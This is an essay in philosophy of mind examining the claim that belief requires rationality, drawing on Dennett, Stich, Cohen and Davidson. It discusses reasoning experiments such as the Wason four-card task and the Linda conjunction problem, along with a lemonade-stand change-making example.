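# Can an irrational system have beliefs and make inferences?

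## The argument that nothing can infer irrationally

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such explanations seem to work even when someone thinks badly, since people also say that someone believes two conflicting things or drew the wrong conclusion from what she knew. Many philosophers nevertheless hold that having beliefs requires some degree of rationality, a claim called the rationality constraint. On their view, a creature or machine whose states followed no sensible pattern would have no beliefs at all, rather than having beliefs and reasoning poorly with them. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, count Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis among the constraint's defenders, and argue against it themselves.

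A belief, as the term is used here, is a state of taking something to be true, which normally guides action and serves as a premise for further conclusions. An inference is the mental step from some beliefs or suppositions to another. It happens in a thinker, unlike an argument, which is a set of sentences and can exist unread. A normative standard is a rule for how one ought to reason, such as a rule against contradicting oneself, a law of probability, or the requirement to believe things as firmly as the evidence warrants.

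Experimental psychologists have found that many people break such standards. Stephen Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes some of the results. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave subjects short personality profiles. When a profile suggested that someone was likely to be a Republican but unlikely to be a lawyer, subjects rated the person as more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. This is impossible, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues told people that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then admitted that they had invented the scores. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did.

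Stich sided with the psychologists. Some philosophers had replied to them that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. Stich drew the most radical of these replies from Dennett's theory of belief.

1. A system (a person, an animal, a machine) has beliefs only if one can treat it as an intentional system.
2. An intentional system is rational throughout. It believes what it ought to believe, wants what it ought to want, and acts accordingly.
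3. A system that infers irrationally is not rational throughout.
4. So a system that infers irrationally has no beliefs.
5. Inference generates beliefs, so whatever infers has beliefs.
6. So a system that infers irrationally does not infer.

Step 6 looks absurd, and the argument relies on that absurdity. Anything that infers irrationally makes inferences, so if inferring irrationally implies not inferring, nothing infers irrationally. Stich described the argument as a reductio, which refutes a claim by deriving an absurdity from it.

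### Three stances toward a chess computer

Steps 1 and 2 rest on a theory about what it takes to predict something. Dennett (1971) introduced the theory in *Intentional Systems* with the example of someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move.

One option is to take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical energy through its circuits. This always works in principle, but it involves far too many variables to be practical. People use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

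Someone taking the design stance predicts what the machine will do from how it is built to work, regardless of what it is made of. A player who knew the program could work out the machine's move by following the instructions, provided that every part worked properly. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do in this way, without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player is left with the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the aims of chess, the rules and the machine's information about the position, and predicting that the machine will make it. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) generalised the method. One treats the thing as a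 rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict this way.

Dennett argues that there is no point in ascribing beliefs to a thing unless one also supposes that it is rational enough to believe what follows from them. His example is a mouse that can see a cat by the left-hand hole and cheese by the right-hand one. We expect the mouse to go right. That expectation depends on two ascribed beliefs (there is a cat on the left; if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left) and on the assumption that the mouse will draw the conclusion that follows from them. Without that assumption, we could not predict what the mouse would do from its beliefs, since a mouse with exactly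 those beliefs might do anything.

This is a good reason for connecting belief with rationality, but it supports a weaker claim than step 2. To predict the mouse, we need to assume only that it makes one easy inference, not that it believes every consequence of its beliefs. Dennett came close to conceding this in 1981, when he wrote that the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, and that the system need only be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter at the moment.

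Step 1 also has a weak spot, because it moves from what one can usefully *ascribe* to a system to what the system *has*. In the 1971 paper, Dennett declined to make that move. He held that to call the computer an intentional system was to say that ascribing beliefs to it yields predictions, and that whether it "really" had beliefs was a misplaced worry. Ten years later he took the bolder position that anything the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that being a believer consists in being predictable in that way. The argument needs this later position. Without it, an irrational system might have beliefs even if nobody could predict its behavior by ascribing them.

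Stich claimed only that Dennett had "at least flirted" with the argument, and added that for his own purposes it hardly mattered whose argument it was. One passage in Dennett's 1971 paper can be read as accepting it. Dennett wrote that when a person sincerely avows contradictory beliefs, we can neither take the person's word nor reject it comfortably, and "there is no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse". But he granted in the same paper that any actual intentional system will fall short of the ideal, and that some of its rules of inference may be invalid. As an observer finds more of these flaws, predictions from belief become more cumbersome, and eventually the observer abandons them for the design stance. This change is gradual, whereas in Stich's version of the argument a system loses all its beliefs with its first bad inference.

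### Valid, but conditional

There is nothing wrong with the logic. Steps 1, 2 and 5 link up into a chain:

infers → has beliefs → is an intentional system → is rational throughout

Anything that meets the first condition must also meet the last, so anything that fails the last also fails the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

As Stich was careful to point out, the argument implies only that if people have beliefs, they are rational, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they have any. A psychologist could accept every step, point to the Republican lawyers, and conclude that people don't believe anything. A defender of human reason could also accept every step and look in the experiments for some misunderstanding that makes the subjects' answers sensible. The argument excludes only what the psychologists thought they were doing, which was describing beliefs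 that people had reached by bad inferences.

Showing that people really are rational takes a separate argument, and the obvious one appeals to evolution. Dennett had suggested that we could take the intentional stance toward creatures on a distant planet if we had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them. Stich filled in the reasoning: selection favours ways of inferring that mostly yield true beliefs, and such ways of inferring are rational. He rejected both claims. Against the first, he cited John Garcia's experiments with rats. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After one such episode the rats avoided the flavour, although the radiation had caused the illness. If most sickness among wild rats also has causes other than food, then a rat that "concludes" that the food was to blame is usually wrong. Selection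 could favour the habit anyway, because a rat that avoids safe food only misses a meal, while eating poison can kill it. Stich admitted that he was guessing about what makes wild rats ill, but his objection requires only that such a case be possible, and a student of evolution would find nothing puzzling in it.

### Two meanings of "irrational system"

The word "irrational" has not been defined yet, and the argument changes a great deal depending on its definition. An irrational system might be one that sometimes breaks normative standards, or one that always breaks them.

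If "irrational" means sometimes irrational, step 3 is trivially true, because a single lapse, such as a mistake in adding up a bank balance, is enough to stop someone being "rational throughout". But steps 1 and 2 together then imply that only perfect reasoners have beliefs. A perfect reasoner believes every logical consequence of what it believes, which is more than any finite creature could compute. Smithies and colleagues conclude that if belief requires perfect rationality, human beings never believe anything. That is a reason to reject the premises, and hardly anyone defends them in this form.

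In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, which first appeared in 1981, Stich (2011) suggested why arguments that nothing can infer irrationally can look better than they are. If we define "belief" as the kind of state that ideally rational systems have, it is a tautology that nobody has irrational beliefs, but only in that technical sense of "belief". In the ordinary sense, we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his balance and believes the result.

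Now suppose that "irrational" means irrational throughout. Picture a system that registers a cat on the left and then goes left, or falls asleep, or concludes that today is Tuesday, with no more pattern on the next occasion. For this case the premises can be much milder:

- 2\*. An intentional system is rational to some degree.
- 3\*. A system that breaks normative standards throughout is not rational to any degree.

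The argument is still valid, and many philosophers would accept it, but its conclusion is now weaker. It implies only that a thoroughly chaotic system cannot make inferences. It does not rule out bad inferences by the man with the bank balance.

The danger is in defending only the mild premises and then drawing the drastic conclusion, which they don't support. W. V. Quine observed that blatant inconsistency is the best evidence we could have that we have misdescribed someone's beliefs, and Dennett used this observation to support his theory. The observation is plausible and fits 2\*, but it doesn't show that a person who makes a subtle mistake has no beliefs, or has made no mistake.

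The experiments that worried Stich fall between the two meanings. They show most people making the same error on the same type of problem, while the rest of their thinking is mostly in order. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, another of Stich's opponents, distinguished errors of performance from errors of competence. Errors of performance have causes such as inattention or poor memory, and resemble slips of the tongue. An error of competence would be a fault in the underlying ability to reason, as if a speaker had learned a wrong grammar. Cohen accepted that people make errors of performance but denied that normal people have faults of competence. Stich thought that they could and very likely did. The drastic argument settles this dispute in a way that neither side could want, because it rules out even the slips that Cohen allowed. The mild argument doesn't settle it, since a thinker with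 a faulty grasp of probability may reason well enough about cats, trains and money to count as a believer.

### Ways to respond

One could accept the argument in its drastic form and redescribe every apparent bad inference as something else. People sometimes do this. Dennett pointed out that when a friend's behaviour makes no sense, we wonder whether he failed to hear or doesn't know the language before we question his reason. But if we did this in every case, we would lose the ordinary explanation of the bank balance, and the psychology of reasoning would have no subject matter.

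Stich himself proposed that ascribing beliefs to people presupposes that they are *similar to us*, not that they are rational. We make mistakes in arithmetic and probability, so we have no trouble describing others who make them. We can't imagine sincerely asserting a flat contradiction, so we can't make sense of someone else believing one. This accounts for Quine's observation without any ideal of rationality, and it matches how people actually talk about error. But Stich acknowledged that, on this account, we can't ascribe beliefs to minds that work very differently from ours. Dennett's aliens could be completely unlike humans and still have beliefs, so long as they behaved sensibly. On Stich's account, it is unclear what we could say about a system that reasons well by a route no human would take. Smithies and colleagues require neither rationality nor similarity to us. They hold that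 a disposition to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it, whatever the rest of the thinker's mind is like.

A more popular response keeps the rationality constraint but requires less rationality, as in the mild version above. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argued that an agent can have beliefs even if its ability to deduce things from them is imperfect. Smithies and colleagues count Stich's own 1990 work among the defences of a rationality constraint, so his disagreement with Dennett turned out to be partly one of degree. It is hard for this response to specify how much rationality is enough. In 1971 Dennett had mocked the idea of a fixed allowance of error, comparing it to a chess rule that counts any game with no more than *k* illegal moves as legal. Players who regularly make three illegal moves without noticing are breaking the ordinary rules rather than following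 more lenient ones.

The comparison is a good one, but it supports the opposing view at least as much. Those players are still playing chess, even though the rules forbid every illegal move, because playing by the rules takes far less than perfect obedience. Similarly, a standard of reasoning can condemn every contradiction while a person who commits a few remains a believer. The threshold for being a believer remains vague, as it does for playing chess, where someone who breaks the rules often enough is just moving pieces around a board.

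One can also dispute only step 5, because not every inference starts from a belief or ends in one. A detective who suspects nobody in particular may suppose that the butler did it and work out where the butler must have been at nine, without believing either the supposition or the conclusion. Smithies and colleagues mention a patient with Cotard delusion, whose sufferers report that they are dead. On a visit to South Africa, the patient reasoned that since it was hot and they were dead, they must be in hell. Some philosophers classify delusions as imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. If they are right, this patient drew a conclusion from a premise they did not believe.

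So step 5 is too strong as it stands. But correcting it may not show that irrational inference is possible, because the detective has thousands of ordinary background beliefs and the argument concerns a system with none. An opponent of the argument would have to explain how a thinker could suppose things without ever believing anything. This is even harder if Paul Boghossian is right that to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion, because taking one thing to support another looks very much like believing something.

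## Students who fail a four-card logic test

Stich's main example of people who infer badly comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. An experimenter lays out four cards and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces show A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter then states the rule that if any of these cards has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

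Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would make the rule false. So a card is worth turning only if it might be one of those.

- The A might have an odd number on the back, which would break the rule. Turn it.
- The K can't break the rule, which says nothing about consonants. Leave it.
- The 2 can't break the rule either. A vowel on the back would fit it, and so would a consonant, because the rule doesn't say that *only* vowels go with even numbers. Leave it.
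- The 7 might have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule. Turn it.

The correct answer is the A and the 7, but few people give it. Stich reports that five out of 128 students solved an abstract puzzle of this kind, and Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) put the usual success rate below 10%. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) break down early results: 46% of people chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, 7% chose the A, the 2 and the 7, and 4% chose correctly. These four groups, 90% of the total, all chose the A, but most of the people in them left out the 7.

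People do much better on some versions of the test. In one experiment that Stich cites, the subjects looked at envelopes instead of cards, and the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp on it. The logic is the same, with the sealed envelope in place of the A and the envelope with the wrong stamp in place of the 7. Of the 24 subjects, 22 got it right.

The oddest result comes from a version in which each card has a left half and a right half, one of them masked. Subjects are asked which masked halves they need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on its left also has one on its right. Suppose a subject says she needs to see only the masked half of the card with a circle on its left. The experimenter unmasks that card and the one with no circle on its right, which corresponds to the 7. There is a circle under both masks, so the second card breaks the rule.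 Many subjects agreed that this card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first one.

Stich used the puzzle against Dennett's claim that no coherent description in terms of beliefs fits someone who reasons badly. A coherent description of these subjects seems easy to give. They understand the problem and have no false beliefs about what the experimenter is asking. Some of them believe, and vigorously insist, that they must see the cards corresponding to the A and the 2. They are wrong because they reasoned badly. If this description is right, people can infer irrationally, and the argument that they can't has a false premise. Anyone who wants to defend that argument has to reject part of the description, and the easiest part to reject is that the subjects reasoned badly.

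### A different reading of the rule

The students may have understood the rule differently and correctly answered the question they thought they were asked. In conversation, "if" often suggests "only if". A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" usually also means that an untidy room brings no ice cream. Someone who read Wason's rule this way would think that vowels go with even numbers and consonants with odd ones. An experiment in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* provides some evidence that people tend towards this reading. Under time pressure, participants accepted 63% of valid arguments from abstract "if" sentences and 62% of invalid arguments that this reading would make valid.

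But the popular answers are still wrong on this reading, because subjects would have to turn all four cards. If consonants must go with odd numbers, the K might break the rule with an even number on its back, and the 2 might break it with a consonant. Wason also told subjects not to assume the converse, with explanations and examples, but according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, very few of them answered correctly even then.

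A subject might also take "one side" to mean the side facing up, so that the rule concerns only cards that show a letter. On that reading, choosing only the A would be correct. The version with masks rules out this misreading because both halves of each card face the subject, and Stich says that such changes make little difference to the results.

Misreading the rule is least likely to explain the mistake of the people who saw the rule broken. They agreed that the second card made the rule false, so that card could refute the rule however they had read it. Yet they still denied that they had needed to look at it.

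### The most informative cards

Oaksford and Chater offered a more ambitious defence. They suggested that people treat the puzzle like a question about the world and try to learn as much as possible from each observation. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. It makes sense to ask someone who has eaten tripe how they feel. It also makes sense to ask someone who feels sick what they have eaten, although this person corresponds to the 2 card and can't refute the hypothesis. Asking a healthy person whether they have eaten tripe might refute it, but most healthy people haven't eaten any.

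To make this precise, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses about the cards. Either the rule holds, or letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other. They measure a person's uncertainty between the two in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H)

Here P(H) is the probability the person gives to hypothesis H, and the sum runs over both hypotheses. Uncertainty is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when the person is sure of one. A card's value is how much turning it should reduce uncertainty on average, given what might be on the back.

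The values depend on how common vowels and even numbers are. Suppose both are rare, with a vowel on one card in ten and an even number on one in ten of the rest. If the rule holds, about 53% of the cards with even numbers have vowels on the back, compared with only 10% if letters and numbers are unrelated. So a vowel behind the 2 would be good evidence for the rule. A vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, but the chance of finding one there is only 10% even if letters and numbers are unrelated, so we will usually learn very little by turning the 7.

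With the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, the formula gives these values in bits for that case, and for a second case in which a fifth of the letters are vowels and half of the numbers are even:

| Card | Vowels and even numbers both rare | A fifth vowels, half even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| K | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

When both are rare, the most valuable card to turn over is the A, followed by the 2, the 7 and the K, and people's choices follow the same order. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) describes a study of 351 people in which 69% chose the card corresponding to the A, 49% the 2, 26% the 7 and 19% the K. The theory is about good inquiry, so it is impressive that it predicts the order of popularity of choices that looked like mistakes.

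However, the second column is closer to the puzzle people face. About a fifth of letters are vowels and half of all whole numbers are even, and with those figures the 7 is several times as informative as the 2 on average. Oaksford and Chater answer that people assume rarity by default, because the properties that matter in everyday causal claims are usually rare. That may well be true, but then people are applying a good habit to a problem it doesn't fit. The instructions in Stich's example also ask which hidden parts one needs to see to settle the question "decisively" for these four cards, and nobody can do that from the A and the 2, however informative they are on average.

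This theory does more to explain the mistake than to excuse it. Stich had already allowed for such errors, since he thought that many bad inferences come from using a strategy outside the area where it works well. Someone who reasons this way has a sensible habit but still holds a badly supported belief about the cards, and Stich's argument requires only that the person hold such a belief.

### Guessing and matching

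Some subjects may not have reasoned at all. They may have guessed or "matched", which means picking the cards the rule mentions without thinking about what is on the back. A person who did either made no inference from the rule, so she isn't an example of bad inference.

Ragni and colleagues found evidence against one version of this idea, in which people guess about each card separately. Separate guesses would scatter the answers over many combinations. In the study of 351 people, the answers had an entropy (a measure of how scattered they were) of 2.8 bits. Ragni and colleagues then simulated the experiment 10,000 times, keeping each card's overall popularity but making every choice independent of the others. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none came out as low as 2.8. So people were choosing cards in combination, and separate guesses can't be the whole explanation. Matching is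 still possible, because a person who picks the cards named in the rule will also take the A and the 2 together.

Psychologists still disagree about how people choose their answers in this task. Ragni and colleagues counted 15 theories of it, called this "embarrassing for cognitive science", and argued that the evidence eliminated nearly all of them. Critics replied, in an abstract that appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), that the field is still far from narrowing down the theories. Stich's description covers both the low success rate, which is undisputed, and how people reach the wrong answer, which is disputed. His best cases are therefore the people who argued for their choices, since they at least took something to support them, though some may have thought of their reasons afterwards.

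### Cohen's defence of human competence

L. Jonathan Cohen's defence was that mistakes like these are errors of performance, not of competence. Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, began with an oddity. The students who do so badly in psychologists' experiments are the same people who go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. His main argument, though, was about where the rules of good reasoning come from:

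1. The evidence for any rule of reasoning is people's intuitions about particular cases, their "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that one thing follows from another.
2. To work out how people *ought* to reason, one looks for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. A few stray intuitions don't matter. Philosophers call the result a reflective equilibrium.
3. To describe people's *competence*, a psychologist looks for the simplest set of principles that predicts most of the same intuitions.
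4. Both theories idealise the same evidence in the same way, so they contain the same principles.
5. So the competence of normal people matches the rules they ought to follow, and their mistakes are only errors of performance.

If someone claimed to have discovered that people's competence differs from the rules, Cohen would treat the discovery as evidence that the rules needed revising. In his view, no experiment could show that the competence was at fault.

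The argument starts from the reasonable thought that logicians have to test their principles against something, and it's hard to see what they could use if no inference ever struck anyone as good or bad. Some experiments also suggest that people know more logic than they show on Wason's puzzle. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, argued that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognising them, and suggested that they often represent the problem incompletely. In an early variant of the puzzle, people made a series of choices with immediate feedback. Nearly all began with cards like the 2, and all soon switched to cards like the 7.

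The envelope result is weaker support than it seems, even though those subjects applied the right logic almost without error. Ragni and colleagues note that the postage rule helped only people who were familiar with such rules, so the subjects may have been drawing on memory. Other easy versions also change the question from whether a rule is true to whether someone might be breaking it, so a person can do well on them and still be bad at testing hypotheses. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for underage drinkers, and according to Nautilus 75% of them chose correctly. Across 228 experiments, Ragni and colleagues found that the correct choice made up 64% of the four main answers in versions about permissions and duties, 29% in versions with everyday facts, and 19% in abstract ones.

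Stich objected that Cohen had borrowed the idea of competence from linguistics, where competence is expected to vary between people. French and Korean speakers have different grammatical competences, and so do an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter. Cohen assumed that everyone has the same competence in reasoning, and the only support Stich could find for this was a brief suggestion that it might be innate. Whether people differ in their reasoning competence is a question for research, and Stich thought the experiments made large differences very plausible.

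If competences do vary, Cohen's method yields a different set of rules for each of them, and he has to say which set is correct. He could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then nobody could criticise an inference that matched the thinker's own bad habits. Or he could go with the majority. But most people ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Stich thought it obvious that they reason badly even though they are the majority. Rysiew (2008) gives a similar example in *Rationality Disputes*. Most people may find the gambler's fallacy acceptable even after reflection, but a fair coin still isn't "due" to land heads.

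Stich himself proposed that when we criticise an inference, we compare it with the principles that *experts* in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. This fits what happens when people learn some statistics: they find regression to the mean counterintuitive, but come to distrust their intuition rather than the statisticians. The proposal doesn't settle who the experts are, and experts disagree. Oaksford and Chater, for example, think that Wason judged his subjects by an outdated philosophy of science. But no expert thinks that one can tell whether the rule about the four cards is true without looking behind the 7.

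Stich has the stronger argument. He only needs to show that people's competence could be faulty, and Cohen's argument rules this out only by assuming that everyone has the same competence. The evidence from feedback doesn't establish Cohen's view either, because people who improve with practice may be learning a new principle. Even if Cohen is right about competence, the slips he allowed are bad inferences, so people still infer badly.

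### Linda the bank teller

People make similar errors when judging probability, which suggests that the problem is not just some peculiarity of one puzzle. A better-known counterpart to Kahneman and Tversky's Republican lawyer example describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects ranked several statements about her by probability. Rysiew reports that 89% of undergraduates with no training in probability ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". So did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction error.

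The usual defence is again that the wording misleads people. Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" might seem to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by showing each person only one of the two statements, as Collins recounts in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. People who saw the longer statement gave it an average rank of 3.3 out of 5, where 1 is the most probable, and people who saw the shorter one gave it 4.4. The second group never saw the longer statement, so it could not have suggested the extra meaning to them.

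Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. They found the error again with Linda and no sign that ambiguous wording caused it. But they found no error with a second character, James, so the effect depends on the story.

González, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy in rats*, looked for the error in animals that can't misread a sentence. Their rats learned that one sound brought food only when a light came on with it. When a piece of metal hid the bulb, the rats behaved as if the light was on. This is suggestive at best, because a rat that can't see the bulb may just be guessing that it is lit, which is different from treating "sound and light" as more probable than "sound".

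### How much irrationality the results show

These experiments refute the strict version of the rationality constraint, which requires a believer to be rational throughout. They also count against a milder version, which allows occasional mistakes but not reliably making the same mistake on the same kind of problem. Most of the Stanford students made the conjunction error, and it would be absurd to conclude that they had no beliefs about Linda. A defender of the milder version could reply that such errors don't count if the underlying competence is sound, but then the constraint would allow all the bad inferences it was supposed to exclude.

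The results don't count against the weakest version, on which a believer must be rational to some degree, and it is hard to see how an experiment of this kind could. To mark an answer as a mistake, the experimenter has to assume that the subject understood the instructions, remembered the rule, and meant her choice as an answer, which means treating her as mostly rational. The wrong answers are also far from random, since most people correctly turn the A and leave the K.

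Even the subjects who still defended their choice after seeing a card that broke the rule agreed that the card broke it. This is good evidence that they understood the rule and had only misjudged how to test it. If someone saw a vowel on one side of a card and a 7 on the other, and sincerely said that the card fitted the rule, we would start to doubt that she understood the word "if".

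## A boy who gives the wrong change

Most everyday mistakes don't make us doubt that a person understands what they are doing. In Stich's simplest example, a neighbourhood boy running a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich would first assume that the boy "is not yet very good at doing sums in his head", rather than that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

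Suppose a glass costs 12 cents and the customer pays with a quarter. The boy owes 13 cents in change but hands over 11. At least four explanations fit, and each leads us to expect something different from him next.

- **He has a false belief about coins.** He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, and he subtracted 12 from 23 correctly. In that case he will go wrong with every quarter, and he would happily swap one of his own for 23 pennies.
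- **He wants to cheat.** He knows that he owes 13 cents. His mistakes will always be in his own favour, and he will make fewer of them with customers who count their change.
- **He subtracted badly.** He knows what the coins are worth and wants to be fair, but he worked out that he owed 11 cents. Some of his mistakes will favour the customer, and he may correct himself if he does the sum again.
- **No belief explains it.** He worked out the 13 cents correctly, but two pennies stuck to his palm. If someone asks what he owed, he will say 13.

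If the boy gave the wrong change because of an odd belief about coins, a dishonest motive or the sticky pennies, his reasoning would still be faultless. Only the bad subtraction is a bad inference. Anyone who argues that nothing can infer irrationally has to rule out bad subtraction every time, although most customers would think of that explanation first.

### Why interpreters assume good sense

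Philosophers who deny that an irrational system can have beliefs usually start from the problem of understanding a stranger. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary. Suppose the speakers agree to every sentence of the form "q ka bu q". If "ka" means "and" and "bu" means "not", they believe that it is raining and not raining. Quine thought that the linguist should blame the translation, because the linguist is much more likely to have made a mistake than the speakers are to accept obvious contradictions. This applies the principle of charity, the rule of interpreting others so that their beliefs come out largely true and consistent.

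Davidson applied charity to minds as well as languages, and argued that interpreters can't do without it. In one example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but in different positions. Your companion may have misjudged where the second mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. You can work out what he believes about the boat if you know what he means by the word, and you can work out what he means if you can assume that he sees the boat clearly. If you can assume neither, his remark could mean anything, as long as you attribute a strange enough belief to him.

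Actions raise the same difficulty. Dennett describes a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett avoids this circularity by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

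Davidson also argued that a belief needs many true beliefs around it to be about anything in particular. He asked whether we can be sure that ancient people who supposedly believed the earth was flat were thinking about the earth, if they didn't think of it as a large, solid body that circles a hot star. They may not have needed to know any astronomy, but the point is easier to accept for the boy and his quarter. To believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, he has to know that it is a coin, that people buy things with coins and that a cent is a unit of money. If he knew none of this, we would have no reason to say that his belief is about quarters rather than buttons.

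These are good arguments for assuming that a believer gets most plain matters right, but not that he gets everything right. The customer who thinks that the boy subtracted badly has already charitably assumed that he was subtracting, just as an experimenter has to assume that people understood the card puzzle before marking their answers wrong.

A more ordinary reason for charity may also be that it helps us predict people. If we only call the boy irrational, we can't predict what he will do next. Suppose a regular customer notices that he always gives 11 cents in change when someone pays for one glass with a quarter, and gets every other sum right. She can predict his next mistake, and she would predict worse if she insisted that his arithmetic was perfect. If charity is justified by its predictions, then we should set it aside whenever we can predict better by attributing a specific error.

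### A failure within the house of reason

Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational. In a 1982 essay, he called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". A person can be irrational only because most of what they think and do makes sense, while a stone can't be irrational, because it has no reasons to depart from.

He still found irrationality puzzling. When we explain an action by a belief and a desire, we show why it seemed sensible to the person. If the explanation succeeds, the action no longer looks irrational, but if it fails, it is hard to say that the person acted for a reason at all.

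Davidson's solution was that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. This often happens between people. If I want you to come into my garden, I might grow a beautiful flower there, and you might come in to look at it. My desire for you to come in caused your desire to see the flower, but it wasn't your reason for coming in. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen inside one person, if the mind has parts that are each fairly sensible but partly cut off from one another. He described a young man who wishes he had well-shaped calves and comes to believe that he does. The wish explains why he would enjoy the belief, but it isn't evidence for it.

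This account works better for wishful thinking than for the lemonade stand, because the boy had no wish to arrive at 11 and people can get a sum wrong without having a divided mind. But the idea that an error needs a background of competence still applies. The boy's "11" counts as a wrong answer because he was trying to work out the change and knew roughly how to do it. Davidson's view therefore allows for bad inferences, so long as they are the exception.

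### The hard line

Stich found two positions in Dennett's writings, sometimes in the same paper, and called them the hard line and the soft line. The hard line keeps the perfectly rational intentional system as the model of a believer, and plays down the difference between that model and real people. On this view, when someone makes a mistake, an observer can't describe them coherently in terms of belief and has to look at how their mind is built. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that the presuppositions of intentional explanation "put prediction of lapses in principle beyond its scope".

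One of Dennett's examples helps explain why he thought so. He imagined two robots that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's. Sally computes differently, so its delays and errors may not match hers. Dennett held that we can predict either robot's actions equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to it. On this view, a belief belongs to a pattern of sensible action that all three share, while errors depend on the internal processes that produce the action.

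People often explain errors by citing beliefs. Stich describes an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both are ordinary explanations, and both describe a man who reasoned badly from his beliefs. Stich argues that without such explanations, we would struggle to say when someone deserves blame or has an excuse, or who is quick-witted and who is absent-minded.

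The hard line also fails for desires, because a perfectly rational system wants only what it ought to want. Stich's character Brown collects spiders. He doesn't find them pretty and they aren't worth any money, but he wants a species that lives only in the desert, so he spends his holiday in Nevada although he dislikes hot weather. He isn't exactly irrational, but nobody would say that he *ought* to want that spider, so the hard line implies that he doesn't want it.

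Dennett (1981) replied to the lemonade case in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. As *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago, 2006) summarises the reply, a real mistake might come from a miscalculation or a brief malfunction in the brain, and then we shouldn't expect to find beliefs and desires that make it reasonable. The boy had no reason to give 11 cents instead of 13. Dennett also pointed out that the rest of the boy's behaviour makes good sense. If the customer mentions the missing two cents, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over the money, because we take him to believe that he gave the right change and to want to be honest.

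Dennett is right that nothing the boy believes makes 11 the correct answer. But his reply supports most of Stich's argument. The boy is surprised because he *believed* he had given the right change, and he got that belief from an arithmetic mistake. So a system can have a belief it reached by bad reasoning, even if no other belief explains the mistake.

A defender of the hard line could still say that the boy's reasoning stopped at the malfunction, and that the malfunction, not an inference, produced the belief. That might be true of a momentary lapse. It is much less plausible for a child who has learned a wrong method of subtraction, uses it every time, and can explain each step to anyone who asks. Nothing in him has malfunctioned, because he is using the method as he learned it to find out how much he owes.

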